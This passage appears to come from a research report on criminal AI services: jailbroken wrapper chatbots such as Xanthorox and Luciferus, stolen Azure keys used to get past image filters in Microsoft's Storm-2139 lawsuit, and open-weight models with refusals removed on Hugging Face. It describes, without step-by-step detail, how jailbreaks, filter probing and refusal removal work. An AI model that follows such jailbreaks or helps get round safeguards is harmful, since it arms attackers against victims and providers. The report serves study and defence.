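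Much less is known about the other two, MessiahGPT and DIG AI. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reports that the security company Trellix has described how MessiahGPT's seller markets it, and Paubox gives the prices. Underhill (2026), in *DIG AI*, describes DIG AI as an uncensored dark-web tool that researchers identified in 2025.

| Product | Claim | Price | Who examined it | Advertisement, product or code | Findings |
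|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | Custom models on the seller's own servers | $300 a month; $2,500 a year for an advanced package | Sancho and colleagues; Google Threat Intelligence Group | Product; Google also investigated the use of its own models | Usable code; no working internet access; Gemini and other companies' products underneath |
| Nytheon AI | Uncensored models for code, translation and images | Not known | Simonovich | Website code, traffic and model data | Six open-weight models, five with the same jailbreak |
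| DIG AI | Uncensored answers | Not known | Described by Underhill | Unclear | Quality unclear |
| MessiahGPT | Ransomware, phishing kits, programs that steal information, advice on fraud | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Trellix, reported by Ticong | Advertisement | Marketed to criminals; quality unclear |
| Luciferus | A proprietary model with 120 billion parameters and no moral limits | $35 to $75 a month on a forum; $22 to $47.14 on its website | Sophos, reported by Markovic | Advertisement and one test of the product | Wrote malware that Sophos did not run; possibly based on Qwen |

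Xanthorox did best in the tests. Sancho and colleagues asked it for a program that runs hidden malicious code and another that disguises the workings of a web script. Both answers were readable, came with instructions and did what the researchers had asked. But the switch for internet access only produced an error message, and the chatbot had no information about fairly recent software flaws. It also had no stolen data, though it would write programs to sort through such data.

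Sancho and colleagues did not test whether Xanthorox could make phishing pages, because its seller threatened to close the account of anyone who made them. Xanthorox's terms forbid illicit activities, and its creator describes it as a tool for ethical hacking. The creator also sells a version called Agentex, which supposedly produces a finished ransomware program from a description. The researchers could judge Agentex only from a demonstration video.

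Xanthorox revealed its system prompt as soon as the researchers asked for it. The prompt contained a jailbreak and instructions to behave like a flirtatious woman. A seller who controlled the model could have removed its refusals directly, so the jailbreak suggested that the model belonged to someone else. The chatbot identified its model as Google's Gemini Pro, which is weak evidence on its own, but Google then confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules.

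Google Threat Intelligence Group later reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that its operator had connected them using open-source software. Google disabled every account and project it could link to the service. Scientific American reported that the creator had already told Telegram followers about using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, so losing Gemini may not have ended the business.

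Nytheon AI's operators built it from models anyone could download. Simonovich found six, with 1.8 billion to 20.9 billion parameters, based on models from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba. Five shared a long system prompt that ordered them to swear and to comply with illegal requests. The operators left the sixth largely unaltered, and Simonovich thinks they kept it for when they needed to look legitimate.

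The seller of Luciferus advertised it on 24 August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos could not verify the claim that Luciferus used a proprietary model, and judged with low confidence that it was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

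Sophos also noted that the forum and the website gave different prices, but did not explain why. Each of the three website prices is about 37 per cent lower than its counterpart on the forum, so the two lists may describe the same three plans, with a flat discount for buying directly.

### Mostly fraud, or a real help to beginners

Some observers think the sellers mainly exploit their own customers. Antipov (2026) makes that point about the leaked code in the headline *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (roughly, "Hackers fell for a scam too"). Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often target "script kiddies", people who run other people's attack programs without understanding them. Such buyers are easy to cheat because they can't judge the product and can't easily complain to the police.

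Much evidence besides the leak supports this view. Researchers paid for three of the best-known services of 2023 and received nothing. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes a seller who advertised DarkBERT and three very similar chatbots in a single post, which disappeared after a week. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that a later product, DevilGPT, was mainly a collection of links to other AI tools. They also found a website using the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. That would average over $20,000 per investor, in a market where a seller with 200 paying customers counts as successful.

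A lie about a product's origin is different from a lie about what it does. Xanthorox's seller promised a custom model, but a subscriber who wanted malicious code and received it from Gemini still got roughly what they paid for. A subscriber who wanted live research on a target didn't, and neither did someone who bought the Mistral-based service for its port scanner, a kind of tool that has been available for free for decades.

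Others think even a thin wrapper is dangerous because it gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told Scientific American that would-be criminals no longer need to be professionals. The code from Xanthorox supports this to some extent, as do tests in which WormGPT 4 produced, on request, a ransomware script that appeared to work. A wrapper also saves its users from finding and replacing jailbreaks themselves.

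These tests show that the products will write malicious code, but a beginner still has to get the code onto a victim's computer, avoid detection and deal with whatever goes wrong. *Dark AI*, an analysis by BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, examined tools advertised as able to automate a whole attack. The tools could produce a plan, though it did not always work, and the attack was likely to fail if the user could not interpret the output and carry out each next step. BI.ZONE concluded that even the most advanced of these models could not make up for a lack of technical skill.

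The evidence that AI in general helps criminals is stronger. Researchers at Cisco's Talos studied chat histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, and found hackers of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks and look for exploitable flaws (Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)). But they mostly used mainstream products, such as Claude Code and Gemini, and easily got around the safeguards. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* also finds that most criminals would rather exploit existing models than build their own, because it is cheaper, faster and more reliable.

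If beginners can get the same help from an ordinary chatbot, a wrapper adds only convenience and perhaps a feeling of privacy. Yael Kishon of the security company KELA expects criminal AI to increase the overall threat, but she told Scientific American in 2025 that her company had seen no discussion of Xanthorox on other crime forums. Resale and false advertising are well documented, but nobody has measured the benefit to unskilled buyers, though it is plausible.

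To measure how much a wrapper helps, researchers could give beginners harmless stand-in tasks on an isolated network and randomly assign each person a wrapper, an ordinary chatbot or a search engine. If the wrapper group completed no more tasks than the chatbot group, the wrapper would be adding little. A clear advantage would support concerns about beginners using wrappers. Having skilled attackers do the same tasks would show whether the wrapper narrows the gap between them and beginners or just makes everyone faster.

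Customer records would be even more useful, because they show what people do outside a laboratory. Such records sometimes become available, as with the exposed sessions that Talos studied. For a service like Luciferus, they could show what buyers asked for, whether they got the program working, and whether they paid for a second month. About one in twenty users of the Mistral-based service ever paid, which suggests that most were unimpressed or just curious. Google could also publish how many requests it received from Xanthorox and how many Gemini refused, without naming anyone.

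### How security companies can overstate the threat

Most of what the public knows about these products comes from companies that sell protection against them. Such companies can most easily overstate the threat by treating advertised features as working ones. Cisco Talos inferred from sellers' advertised features that criminals were connecting language models to tools that send email, check stolen card numbers and scan websites for flaws. Some sellers may well have done so, but the Mistral-based service also advertised scanning and had no code for it.

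News reports can spread sellers' claims. In April 2025, Hackread's *Xanthorox AI Surfaces on Dark Web as Full Spectrum Hacking Assistant* described Xanthorox as a fully custom-built platform that could search the web through more than 50 engines. Enterprise Security Tech quoted a commentator, Harr, who found the search feature plausible. When Sancho and colleagues tried the chatbot, it could not access the internet.

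Sellers can profit from this attention. Xanthorox's online shop cited a SlashNext researcher's blog post about the tool as if it were an endorsement. Scientific American reports that the creator was at first frightened by the publicity but was soon boasting about it and selling subscriptions.

Even researchers who look inside a product can overestimate the work its operators have done. Nytheon AI's version numbers, features and several file names closely match those of Open WebUI, a free chat interface that volunteers and companies around the world use. Xanthorox's operator used it too, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Nytheon AI's operators had probably just installed Open WebUI's updates, but Simonovich was impressed that there had been five in nine days, and listed features such as speech recognition and company logins as signs of an ambitious development programme. He also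 gives no examples of the models answering harmful requests, and ends by recommending several products from his employer, Cato Networks.

Another common weakness is the lack of a comparison with ordinary chatbots. Sancho and colleagues write that these chatbots refuse all requests for malicious code, but ChatGPT wrote a malware-like script for LevelBlue in 2023. They report no side-by-side test, so readers can't tell how much of Xanthorox's performance came from its jailbreak and how much any patient user could have gotten for free.

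News reports can also present a successful test as evidence of real attacks. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* says that attackers are actively using WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, and quotes Unit 42 saying much the same. But Unit 42's tests showed only that the products would write malicious material, not that any subscriber had used it against a victim.

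Security companies have also done most of the debunking, and their findings are more convincing when they run against the companies' commercial interest. Positive Technologies gained little by showing that a supposed hacking AI was retelling public articles. Sophos reports that many claims on underground forums remain unvalidated. In the same study, Positive Technologies also argues that defensive products are less autonomous than attackers' tools, which is better for its business, so readers should judge each finding on its own evidence.

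### The same wrapper with a better model

Sancho and colleagues found no sign that Xanthorox's creator had taught the model anything new about hacking, so the product's strength depended entirely on the underlying model. That was a weakness when they tested it, but it also lets the product improve with little work by the seller. When a provider releases a better model, the seller only has to change the model name in the settings and check that the jailbreak still works. Sometimes the provider makes the change itself, as xAI did when it retired Grok 3.

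Sellers who run open-weight models have to wait longer for new abilities. The Positive Technologies study estimates that these models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. By that estimate, downloadable models would match the best hosted models of December 2026 between May 2027 and January 2028. A seller like the one behind Luciferus could then offer them from a rented computer, without needing an account that a model provider could close.

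Recent attacks show how much the underlying models can already do. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used a commercial coding assistant to run around a dozen AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. The agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and this is the first such case it has found.

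The attacker in the Sophos case organised the work like a software company, which a beginner would be unlikely to do. Fully automated attacks are still uncommon. Of the 55 documented cases in the Positive Technologies study, only five involved models acting with little or no human direction, and those five included lawful searches for flaws and laboratory tests. Rapid7 finds that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages.

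Beginners would gain most from agents that can do the steps at which BI.ZONE saw attacks fail. An agent can read an error message, correct its own program and move on to the next stage, so the user needs to understand less. The Positive Technologies study predicts that by December 2027 agents will be able to do hacking tasks that would take an expert about 48 hours, or 24 hours if progress slows and 80 if it speeds up. Even a wrapper as crude as the Mistral-based service could be dangerous if it were built around such an agent.

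Cost may delay the sale of agents at the cheap end of the market. An agent that works on a task for hours can send thousands of requests to a model, which a seller charging $8 a month can hardly afford. The seller would have to charge more, limit use or run the agents on stolen accounts.

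## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure OpenAI access

Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The best-documented case of stolen model access involves image generation. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, alleging that they had used its customers' API keys to make forbidden images with OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Nearly everything known about the group comes from Microsoft's filings and statements, and the allegations remain unproven.

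### How customers' keys became an image service

In July 2024, Microsoft's incident team found someone using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to a feature Microsoft published in May 2025.

An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers. Microsoft says the victims had left their keys exposed on a public platform, which can happen when a programmer publishes code without removing the key. But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company doesn't know exactly how the group got all of the keys. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

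The complaint describes two pieces of software. One let users request pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through a simple form, without writing code. The other was a relay server that passed each request to Azure under a stolen key, saved a copy of the finished picture on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia, and sent the picture back to the user. The requests therefore appeared to come from a paying customer, and Azure had no direct contact with the person making them.

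Azure still ran its external filters on these requests, and by default it also rewrote image requests to make them safer. Microsoft alleges that the group's software tried to prevent the rewriting. It also allegedly showed users when a filter had rejected a request, which let them learn by trial and error what would get through. Users shared the wording that worked, and Microsoft says it has since fixed the weaknesses they found. The group made thousands of harmful images, but the complaint doesn't say how many requests the filters blocked, so it is hard to judge how well the filters worked.

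Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The complaint lists six creators and providers and seven users, although Microsoft's later feature mentions ten. Three of the seven, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules and may just have wanted free images.

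### Why a stolen key is harder to deal with than a resold account

A seller who pays for access, as Kriminal's seller apparently does, bears the loss when the provider closes the account. When someone uses a stolen key, the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, who gets the bill. Closing that customer's account would stop the thieves but also cut off the customer's own products. Cancelling only the key does less harm, but the customer's programs still stop working until someone installs a new key.

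When a key is stolen, abuse warnings also go to the victim instead of the thief. If Microsoft confirms abuse on an account, it emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually allows time to explain or fix the problem. This makes sense when the customer is a careless developer, but a theft victim may not know anything is wrong until the email arrives, and the thief can move on to the next key.

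The complaint is inconsistent about how well cancelling keys worked. One paragraph says the defendants would have kept using the stolen credentials beyond September 2024 if Microsoft hadn't cancelled and replaced them. Another says the scheme continued until at least January 2025. The stray word "DATE" follows, apparently left over from a draft. Both paragraphs could be true if the defendants found new keys.

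### The trade in stolen access in 2026

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, shows that the theft of paid access to language models, which the security industry calls "LLMjacking", has become expensive. According to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), the findings come from investigations at several cloud and model providers, with victims in finance, retail, technology and transport on three continents.

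*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that some reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that a $100,000 bill can build up in minutes, but David and Sugue both give the period as a day.

Google also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited model access for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys, and the low price for unlimited use supports this. Kriminal, whose seller apparently pays for access, limits even its $99 subscribers to about 1,800 messages. If a victim loses $100,000 in a day, that equals a month's payments from nearly 1,700 Jet Night subscribers.

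Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours"), reports a bill of almost $1 million. Half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 a second, so they must have come from automated programs, many users, or both. If the bill covered only those requests, each one cost about $2, more than 300 times the estimated cost of an ordinary Kriminal message, so the requests must have been extremely long. Otherwise, the bill covered a longer period. Antipov's headline also mentions the $60 plan, but David presents Jet Night and the million-dollar losses as separate findings, so this victim wasn't necessarily paying for Jet Night's customers.

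### The legal claims

Most of the people Microsoft accuses of running the service appear to live outside the United States, so Microsoft first had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. It pointed out that two of the group's web addresses ended in .org and .net, which are managed by organisations in Reston, Virginia, and that the relay saved its pictures on a computer in the state. Microsoft argued that if those links were insufficient, the group's use of American companies' services gave it enough ties to the country as a whole.

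The amended complaint makes seven claims. The table lists them, along with whether each would work against a seller like Kriminal's, who apparently pays for access. Those answers are inferences from what each claim requires, and a court might disagree.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Against a seller who pays for access |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Defendants entered Azure's computers without authorisation | Weaker, because the provider let the seller in |
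| Digital Millennium Copyright Act: bypassing access controls | They got past the key system and filters that protect Microsoft's copyrighted software | Only the argument about filters could apply |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act: supplying tools | They distributed tools designed for that purpose | Only the argument about filters could apply |
| Lanham Act, a trademark law | Their images contained hidden data naming Microsoft as the source | Possible for images with such data |
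| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They formed a group that repeatedly committed fraud with stolen credentials | Weaker without stolen credentials |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | They used Microsoft's computers without permission | Weaker, because the provider let the seller in |
| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | They used up customers' funds and disrupted Microsoft's contracts with those customers | Would not apply in the same way, because the seller robs no other customer |

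The list does not include breach of contract, which would be the obvious claim against a paying reseller. But people who use someone else's key may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

Of Microsoft's claims, the copyright ones could matter most to other providers. Microsoft argues that its filters are copyrighted software and that the defendants broke the law partly by getting around them. If a court accepted this, a provider might be able to sue someone who sends jailbreaks from a paid account. On each of the two copyright claims, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million.

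RICO lets Microsoft treat the defendants as one organisation and ask for triple damages. This part of the complaint looks weaker, because it says that the organisation's members worked together for a common purpose but claims only that "at least two" of the defendants are known associates of each other. People who used the same tools after finding them on a message board may not count as an organisation.

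### The seizure and the four names

Microsoft filed the case under seal on 19 December 2024, and the court unsealed it in January, according to Microsoft. By then a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that it called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Keeping the case secret gave the group less chance to move the site or destroy evidence beforehand.

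After the filings became public, people in the channels Microsoft was monitoring guessed who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, including suspected members of the group, emailed those lawyers to blame somebody else. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and suggested that its operators might be stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the figures, and a sender trying to shift blame had reason to exaggerate. Microsoft's investigators say the tips helped them identify defendants.

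On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* had described the original ten defendants as foreign, but Microsoft now said it had also identified members in Illinois and Florida. It withheld both names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

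The problem appears to have gone beyond Microsoft. The complaint alleges that Yuen built a version of the relay for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Krysiak and Tấn allegedly had versions that worked with several companies' AI services.

### No known judgment or criminal case

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals, and in May that it was referring people in the United States and other countries to the police. By early December 2026 there was no public report of an arrest, a criminal charge or a final judgment in the civil case.

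Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases through June 2026, records the seizure in the Storm-2139 case but no arrests or convictions. It does record them in other cases. Microsoft seized the websites of a phishing service called Fake ONNX in November 2024, one month before it sued Storm-2139, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the Fake ONNX group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Nigerian police made arrests over another phishing service, RaccoonO365, three months after Microsoft seized its domains. Microsoft would therefore probably have mentioned an arrest in the Storm-2139 case if it knew of one, although prosecutors can keep charges secret for a long time.

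A likely outcome of the civil case is a default judgment, which a court can give when defendants don't respond. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction in an earlier suit against two unidentified defendants, after nobody objected to the judge's recommendation. If the Storm-2139 case ends the same way, no defendant will have challenged Microsoft's argument that getting around an AI filter violates copyright law, so the ruling would carry less weight against a seller who contested the claim in court.

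### What the lawsuit achieved

Banning the accounts the group used would have hurt their real owners, and cancelling stolen keys only worked until the group got new ones. The lawsuit let Microsoft seize a website it didn't own and gather evidence through the court to identify people. It also frightened some members into informing on each other, which closing an account would probably not have done.

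It is much less clear how much abuse the lawsuit prevented. Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue, but it has not published an estimate of that revenue or a count of forbidden images before and after the seizure. At least three defendants allegedly had their own version of the relay, so losing one website may not have stopped them all. Microsoft also called the case a powerful deterrent, but the losses that Google reported in November 2026 show that the wider trade was thriving almost two years later, though it might have grown even faster without the lawsuit.

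The four named defendants may also be hard to punish. An American court has little practical power over someone in Iran, and nothing in the complaint indicates that any of the four could pay millions of dollars in damages. Their main penalty so far may be that their names are public, which would seriously harm anyone Microsoft had misidentified.

### Why few other providers have sued

Microsoft has unusual experience with this kind of case. Its Digital Crimes Unit has used the courts to seize criminals' websites for more than a decade, and it could adapt that procedure to AI. In June 2026, Microsoft used RICO again, against the operators of two malware families, and disrupted more than 200 of the servers they used to control infected computers. Microsoft's complaint in the Azure case lists six lawyers, and the company says its staff and outside counsel spent months on the investigation. A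 smaller AI company would have to hire investigators and lawyers for a case that might recover no money.

Google has the money and legal skill to bring a case like Microsoft's. In 2025, it brought claims under the same hacking and racketeering laws against people behind a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. It has not announced a similar suit over stolen model access, even though Microsoft's complaint named someone who appeared to have stolen Google keys.

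One reason providers may not sue over stolen access is that the customer usually gets the bill. A provider that insists on payment loses little money directly, and even one that cancels the charge may lose less than a lawsuit would cost. A lawsuit also makes it public that criminals used the provider's service and got past its filters. That publicity probably deterred Microsoft less by the time it sued, because the group was making abusive pictures of celebrities, and many of the files contained hidden data that identified Microsoft's service as their source. Code and phishing emails written with stolen access contain no such data, so the provider can deal with the theft privately.

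## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

A seller who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed doesn't need a stolen API key or an account with a provider. At least four research teams have tried to count these modified models on Hugging Face. Their totals range from a few thousand to more than 15,000, mainly because the teams counted different things.

### How 10a Labs searched

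The most detailed account of who supplies these models is a September 2026 study by 10a Labs. The team searched Hugging Face using 43 terms that strongly suggest a model without refusals and 12 that are more ambiguous, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also reviewed everything published by 15 accounts known for such models. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages where accounts publish a model's files).

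GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30 per cent as false matches. This left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies. Another 547 were merges, which combine the parameters of several models, and 178 were datasets for training models to behave harmfully.

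No human checked GPT-5's decisions, as with the study's sorting of applications, so its error rate is unknown. 10a Labs reports no tests of the models themselves. The true number could be higher, because the search missed private repositories, other websites and models whose publishers avoided the usual words.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who remove models' refusals, and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models, and 61 per cent published just one modified model.

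Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and the largest made 36 per cent. That account takes requests from the public, has about 3,000 discussions on its request page, and automates much of the work. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers, whose models they take once these are public.

Compressing a model means storing each of its parameters less precisely, like rounding 3.14159 to 3.14. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the most common size among these models was about 8 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and needs a good graphics card. Compressed to four bits, it takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Its answers may get a little worse, but they remain good enough for most purposes. Redistributors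 often also package the model as a single file that popular free programs can open.

Each compressed copy is a complete model under a different account, so it remains available after the original is removed. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original and concluded that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce supply.

This is convincing for popular models but less so for the rest. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals averaged fewer than two. 10a Labs doesn't say how many originals had no copies. Deleting one of those would remove it from public view unless someone who had already downloaded it republished it.

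If copies sustain the supply, the few large redistributors seem the obvious place to interrupt it. In the one partial test so far, the second-largest redistributor, which had made 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere, but gives no figure for how many of the models became harder to find.

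Closing the large accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, and the modified ones are incidental to its work. 10a Labs says modified models make up 6 per cent of that account's output, but the 364 copies it counted would be only 1.4 per cent of 26,000. Its figure of 80 per cent for the largest redistributor should therefore be treated with caution too. Other people could also take over the closed accounts' work, since free compression tools are widely available.

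Removing a single model may achieve little if its producer has others. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its producer had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, the same producer still offered another modified version of the model there (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

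### The effect of automation

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals usually required some knowledge of the model's internals. A free tool then automated the process. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

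Monthly figures from ThreatDown, which used a different method, show almost the same jump. They average 94 new models a month from July to October 2025 and 315 from November to February. The average then more than doubled to 671 from March to June 2026, with a peak of 822 in April.

Some of this growth may come from how the two teams counted models. Both included only models that were online when they searched, so they would have missed older ones deleted before then. ThreatDown also searched model names for five words, including the tool's name, so its search was especially likely to find models made with that tool.

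The tool also doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share applied to all 338 a month, about 155 a month showed no sign of the tool, well above the earlier 89. Some of those may have been made with the tool, since about a fifth of all originals give no indication of how they were made. Interest in modified models may also have been growing anyway, as better open-weight models appeared.

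Automating the removal of refusals seems to have kept producers active as well as attracting new ones. Just under half of the automated tool's users produced only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who removed refusals by training a model further.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Lack of skill is now much less of an obstacle. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the job used to need a senior data scientist, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. People can also download a model whose safeguards have already been removed. Lack of incentive still matters, because an ordinary chatbot answers most of what most people ask.

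The tool's developer told WYSU that a language model is a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what it may say. The developer argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. The disagreement is partly about who benefits from easy access, since skilled attackers gain little from a ready-made model except convenience, while curious hobbyists and unskilled criminals gain a great deal.

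### Western and Chinese base models

10a Labs traced 57 per cent of the modified models, including compressed copies, to Western base models and 38 per cent to Chinese ones. One per cent came from other countries, and the origin of the remaining 4 per cent was unclear. Among the Western models it could identify, Meta's Llama accounted for 52 per cent, Google's Gemma for 17 per cent and Mistral's models for 15 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen made up 80 per cent of the Chinese group.

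The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs thinks producers chose Qwen mainly because it was popular and easy to get. Producers' preferences vary. The most prolific user of Chinese models took 61 per cent of its base models from China, while two other leading producers took 83 and 69 per cent of theirs from the West.

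Supply is split so evenly that neither American nor Chinese companies could end it alone by keeping their future models closed. Models that are already public would also remain available, though they would gradually fall behind newer ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest between countries, because such models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

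The base models are still improving. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. When the researchers removed its refusals, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

### Finding modified models through their relatives

Keyword searches miss models whose publishers don't describe them as uncensored. Testing every model would find them, but one computer would need about 13 years just to install the models, since Hugging Face hosts at least 700,000 language models and each takes at least 10 minutes to install.

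Lin, who had also led the study of the 212 underground services, published *Consiglieres in the Shadow* with three colleagues in August 2025. The paper used the links between models instead. Publishers often state which model they started from and which datasets they trained it on. If a model already answers harmful requests and someone trains it further on a dataset full of harmful answers, the new model will probably answer them too, even if its description never mentions refusals.

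Lin's team collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, using searches, a directory of uncensored models and the models behind some online chatbots. It arranged them in a network and drew a link wherever one had been used to make another. Its program then combined information from the neighbours of each item *v* with this formula:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is a list of numbers that summarises the description and origins of a neighbour *u*. W is a table of numbers that the program learns during training. The weight αᵥᵤ sets how much that neighbour contributes to the result for *v*, h′ᵥ, and the weights for *v* add up to one. A second step turns h′ᵥ into a probability that the model is uncensored.

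The team trained the program on 1,218 models labelled uncensored, 1,218 labelled censored and 171 labelled datasets. It correctly classified about 99 per cent of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74 per cent for a simple keyword search. These examples were fairly easy, because most of the uncensored models had a label or directory entry saying so, and the censored ones came from organisations that described their safety training. The program could be considerably less accurate on models with vague or misleading descriptions.

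It labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. To check this, the team put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 models from that group and 22 that it considered censored. The questions covered 11 subjects, from malware to financial advice. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent of them and the censored models 23 per cent. The team counted any reply as an answer unless it contained one of 227 typical refusal phrases. An AI judge rated the uncensored models' replies 4.2 out of 5 for harmfulness and the censored models' replies 1.9.

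Lin's team describes the 84 models as a random sample and says all of them were uncensored. But the team apparently drew only 48 at random, 12 for each of four production methods, and then added the models those 48 were made from. It also doesn't say how many questions a model had to answer to count as uncensored. The test shows a large difference between the two groups, but it doesn't prove that all 11,598 labels are right.

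The uncensored models answered 89 per cent of the malware questions but only 40 per cent of those about adult content. Compressed models answered 68 per cent of the questions, compared with 72 per cent for the models they came from, so a redistributor's compressed copy keeps nearly all of the effect of the producer's change.

In the journal version of Sokhansanj's study, 20 modified models complied with an average of 80 per cent of 50 prompts, compared with 19 per cent for five unmodified models. 10a Labs cited a lower figure for modified models, 74 per cent, from a preprint. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

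Lin's team also searched five platforms other than Hugging Face for the same account and model names, and found 3,826 of the 11,598 models, or 33 per cent. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope had 1,670, and Kaggle, John Snow Labs and WiseModel had 162 between them. Some models were on more than one platform. Smaller platforms often copy models from Hugging Face to expand their selection, so these copies needed no effort from the producers. The search would have missed renamed copies. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenCSG and WiseModel thanked them and promised improvements.

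### Why the totals differ

ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) gives the best-known count of these models. ThreatDown searched Hugging Face for models with any of five words in their names, including "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and found 15,865 repositories. After merging different uploads of the same model, it counted 6,644 distinct models.

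| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Repositories, including copies and base models that never had refusal training | 11,598 | About 179 million, all time |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 | 43.1 million, all time |
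| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories published since January 2024 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, plus merges and datasets | Not reported |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Distinct models with one of five words in their names | 6,644 | More than 22 million in 30 days |

The 179 million is the average number of downloads per model in Lin's study, 15,461, multiplied by the number of models.

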